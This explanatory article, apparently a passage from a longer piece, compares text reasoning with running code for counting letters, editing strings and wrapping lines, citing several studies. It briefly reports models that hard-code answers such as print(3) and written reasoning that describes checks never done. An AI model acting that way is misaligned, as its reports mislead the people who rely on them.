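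The models could carry out long procedures when every step had a recognisable label. Claude Sonnet 5 had a counting capacity of only 89, but it could follow a chain of about 300 links of the form "this word points to that word". Its difficulty with counting was therefore in keeping its place.

Accuracy also fell more suddenly than it would if errors were independent. Under that assumption, accuracy is pⁿ, which falls from 80% to 20% over a range twice as long as the length at which it is 50%. In Dai and Fan's data, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 20% over about a tenth of the model's capacity. So a model can be right at every length someone tries and then fail on a slightly longer list. Capacity also depends on the format. Claude Sonnet 5's dropped from 89 to 19 when section signs replaced the commas.

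A written tally can also look more reliable than it is. Dai and Fan read 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong count, and in 434 of them the final number didn't follow from what the model had written. Some texts described careful checks without containing any counting. In 125 cases, the model numbered its own list instead of the one in the prompt and stopped at a round number. One model gave the correct answer of 198 after abandoning its tally at 93, so even a correct answer may not come from the written count.

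### Why code gives an exact count

When a model writes "seventeen" inside a program, it produces tokens, possibly a single one for the whole word. The tokenizer turns them back into text before the program runs, and Python then compares each of the nine characters with "e". The letters come from the tokenizer's table, so a model can get an exact count without knowing how its tokens are spelled, provided it copies the right tokens into the program.

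If the program reads the text from a file, the model's work also stops growing with the length of the text, because the same line of code counts the e's in a word or a novel. The interpreter may take a million steps, but each step is so reliable that pⁿ stays close to 1.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, tested whether the benefit of using code comes from writing it or from running it. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved problems from 40 types of task, such as arithmetic, sorting and string algorithms. The models either reasoned in words or wrote a program and worked out its output themselves. Python then ran the same programs.

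| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 17.21% |
| Writing a program and simulating it | 17.37% |
| Running the same program | 48.84% |

Writing a program made almost no difference unless a computer ran it. In 33.08% of cases, running the program gave the right answer when the model's simulation of it failed, while in 1.61% the simulation was right and running the program failed. Code in a model's reply is therefore weak evidence that the answer is exact unless the code was actually run.

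More than half of the answers were wrong even with execution, because an interpreter runs a program as written, including its mistakes. Many of these problems are much harder to program than a letter count, so the 48.84% accuracy is weak evidence of how often code fails on character tasks.

### Text and code on letter tasks

Two studies led by Yongchao Chen compared text and code on letters directly. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, asked for both the number of times a letter occurs in a long word and its positions. The results for two OpenAI models, in percent, were:

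| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 24 | 7 |
| Reasoning in text | 71 | 78 |
| Code every time | 100 | 100 |
| Code Interpreter, model chooses | 89 | 87 |

OpenAI's Code Interpreter lets a model write and run programs while it answers. It did better than answering in text but worse than telling the model to use code every time.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSteer*, repeated the letter task as one of 37. CodeSteer is a small model, trained from Llama-3-8B, that tells a larger model whether to reason in text or write code, reviews the result and can ask for another attempt. With its guidance, GPT-4o's average score on all the tasks rose from 53.3 to 86.4. On three string tasks, the success rates in percent were:

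| Task | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, code | GPT-4o, Code Interpreter | GPT-4o with CodeSteer | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counts and positions | 11 | 100 | 89 | 96 | 61 |
| Inserting into strings | 8 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 96 |
| Deleting and modifying | 0 | 64 | 49 | 93 | 60 |

When answering in text, GPT-4o scored 71% on the letter task in the first study and 11% in this one. The two question sets probably differ in difficulty, so neither score is a general measure of accuracy for text answers. Code did better in both studies, though, and o1, an early reasoning model, scored well below code on letters. For counting letters, CodeSteer's more elaborate guidance was slightly worse than always using code. It helped much more with deletions and modifications, where GPT-4o's first program was often wrong.

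The advice to run code whenever possible is sound for questions about characters but too broad for questions in general. Over all 14 tasks in the 2024 study, GPT-4o's average score was nearly the same when it always answered in text (79.9) as when it always used code (80.3). Code was worse at working out dates from a short description, for instance, because one program used today's date instead of the date in the question.

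### Text that has to meet a length rule

A program can wrap an existing paragraph by itself. But someone who asks for "exactly 72 columns" may want new text in which every line has exactly 72 characters. Code can pad the lines with spaces, but if the spacing has to stay normal, the model must choose words that fit. In that case, it makes sense for the model to write a draft, measure its lines with code and revise it.

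Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, tested this way of working. Their method, CodeAdapt, lets an ordinary model alternate between text and code for up to ten turns, and puts two of the model's own successful solutions in the prompt as examples. They compared four models with related models trained for long written reasoning. One of the eight tasks, Collie, asks for text under strict rules, such as a paragraph whose sentences end in given words. The average scores were:

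| Method | Collie | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, reasoning in text | 26.5 | 46.6 |
| With access to code | 41.9 | 48.3 |
| With code and two examples | 53.6 | 66.5 |
| Reasoning model | 39.5 | 61.9 |

Without examples, access to code hardly changed the overall average, and it lowered the score on correcting typing errors from 52.3 to 46.9. With the two examples, that score rose to 70.2, because the models had to learn what to use the code for. On Collie, code helped even without examples, presumably because a program can check rules about words or sentences that a model easily breaks while writing. Collie is the nearest evidence on line wrapping, which none of these studies tested.

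### Do models know when to use code?

The models of 2024 often didn't run code when they needed to. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues gave GPT-4o multiplication problems of increasing size, with Code Interpreter available. It solved the small ones correctly in text and used code for the very large ones. It made its errors on the problems in between, which it still answered in text although the numbers were already too large. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code earlier and got every answer right. So a more capable model can be less reliable if it keeps answering in text when a problem needs code.

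On the letter task, GPT-4o-mini's confidence was also a poor guide to whether text or code would work. When it rated its confidence in each and used the one it had rated higher, it scored 51%, compared with 100% when it had to use code.

General instructions had uneven effects. A published prompt from Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, tells a model to use code for steps that need it but doesn't mention letters or counting. GPT-4o scored 100% on the letter task when the researchers put this prompt directly before the question. It scored 24%, the same as with no instructions, when they supplied the same text as a system prompt, which holds instructions for the whole conversation.

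Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, told the model to number each word, letter or character before it answered a counting question. Writing out the count this way suits a single word but not a long list of identical items.

These results are old, and models now use tools far more often. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, found that the models that reasoned best with code also checked intermediate results and revised failed attempts more often. But a system may still not use a better method when one is available, as Voice mode's answer about "seventeen" showed.

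### What can go wrong when code runs

A model's program may hard-code the answer instead of computing it. If the model has already miscounted the e's in "seventeen" as three, it can write `print(3)`, and running that only repeats the error. Chen, Hao and colleagues saw such programs often enough to build a checker that looks for signs of real computation, such as loops and searches. Without the checker, the average score with CodeSteer fell from 86.4 to 77.3.

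The model may also miscopy the text. Dai and Fan told two models to copy a list of identical items into a tool call, without counting them. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied lists of up to about 420 items correctly, but began to leave out 50 to 200 items when the lists were longer. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to about 448 items correctly, then began to add duplicates, with up to 475 extra items in a copy. A program would count the items in either faulty copy exactly and return the wrong answer with no error message. Ordinary prose is easier to copy because it is less repetitive, but Wen and colleagues also found copying errors in leading models, especially in repetitive strings.

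Dai and Fan recommend passing a reference to the stored text so the model doesn't have to reproduce it. The program should open the user's file or read the original message. This precaution is unnecessary for a single word, because the user can see the word in the code.

Finally, the program may count something other than what the person meant. Python treats capital and small letters as different, and text that looks identical on a screen can consist of different characters. The letter é can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent mark:

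| Text | Question | Result of simple code | What a reader may expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer | How many r's? | 2 | 3 |
| résumé, with é as one character | How many e's? | 0 | 2 |
| résumé, with separate accent marks | How many e's? | 2 | 2 |
| résumé, with separate accent marks | How long is it? | 8 | 6 |
| A thumbs-up emoji with a skin tone | How long is it? | 2 | 1 |

Converting the text to lowercase solves the first problem, and converting it to one standard form removes the difference between the two kinds of é. But no program can determine whether é should count as an e, so the person asking for the count has to specify that.

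Line wrapping has a similar problem. Python's wrapping function counts a Chinese character as one column, but most terminals display it two columns wide, so a line of 72 such characters would take up 144 columns.

### What is left for a person to check

When a model states a count directly, a person has no work to inspect and can check it only by counting again. The model's confidence is no substitute for a recount. Asking the same model again provides only weak evidence, because it may repeat a default answer such as "1".

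When a model writes out its count, a person can compare the letters with the word, follow the running count and see whether the last total matches the answer. Checking takes a few seconds for "seventeen". For a list of 200 items, it takes as long as counting them, and the written-out count may not be what produced the answer.

Checking a count made by code takes hardly more work for a long text than for a short one. A person needs to confirm that the program ran, read the original text and used the intended rule for capitals and accents, and that the model reported the program's result unchanged. Testing the program on a short word with a known count catches many mistakes in the rule.

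A wrapped paragraph is easier to check than to produce. No line may be longer than 72 characters, the first word of each line after the first must be too long to fit on the line before, and the text must match the original when the newlines are replaced with spaces. A short program can check all three conditions, even if the model did the wrapping.

The table gives the simplest route that the evidence supports for each task. The lengths are rough guides because the limits differ between models and formats.

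| Task | Length | Exactness needed | Sufficient route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | Up to 10 letters | An occasional error is harmless | Direct answer from a strong model | GPT-4o scored 89.5% in CharBench, but small models were near chance in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* |
| Counting a letter in a word | Up to about 20 letters | Nearly always right | Spelling with a running count | 96.8% with separate letters in Zhang, Cao and You's test; at least 96% on string length in thinking mode for Larni and colleagues |
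| Counting letters in a longer string | Over about 20 letters | Exact | Code | Written-out counting fell to 56.1% at 30–40 letters in the same 2024 test |
| Finding or editing characters by position | More than a short word | Exact | Code | Substring scores stayed below 8% for Larni and colleagues; insertion rose from 8% with text to 100% with code in *CodeSteer* |
| Wrapping prose for easy reading | Any | Some uneven lines are harmless | Direct writing | The best open model found 77.9% of line ends in T-Tech's test |
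| Wrapping at 72 columns | More than a few lines | Exact | Code | No direct comparison; one wrong break can shift every later line |
| Counting identical items | More than a few dozen | Exact | Code that reads the original text | Median capacity of 50 items, and copying errors above about 420, in Dai and Fan's tests |
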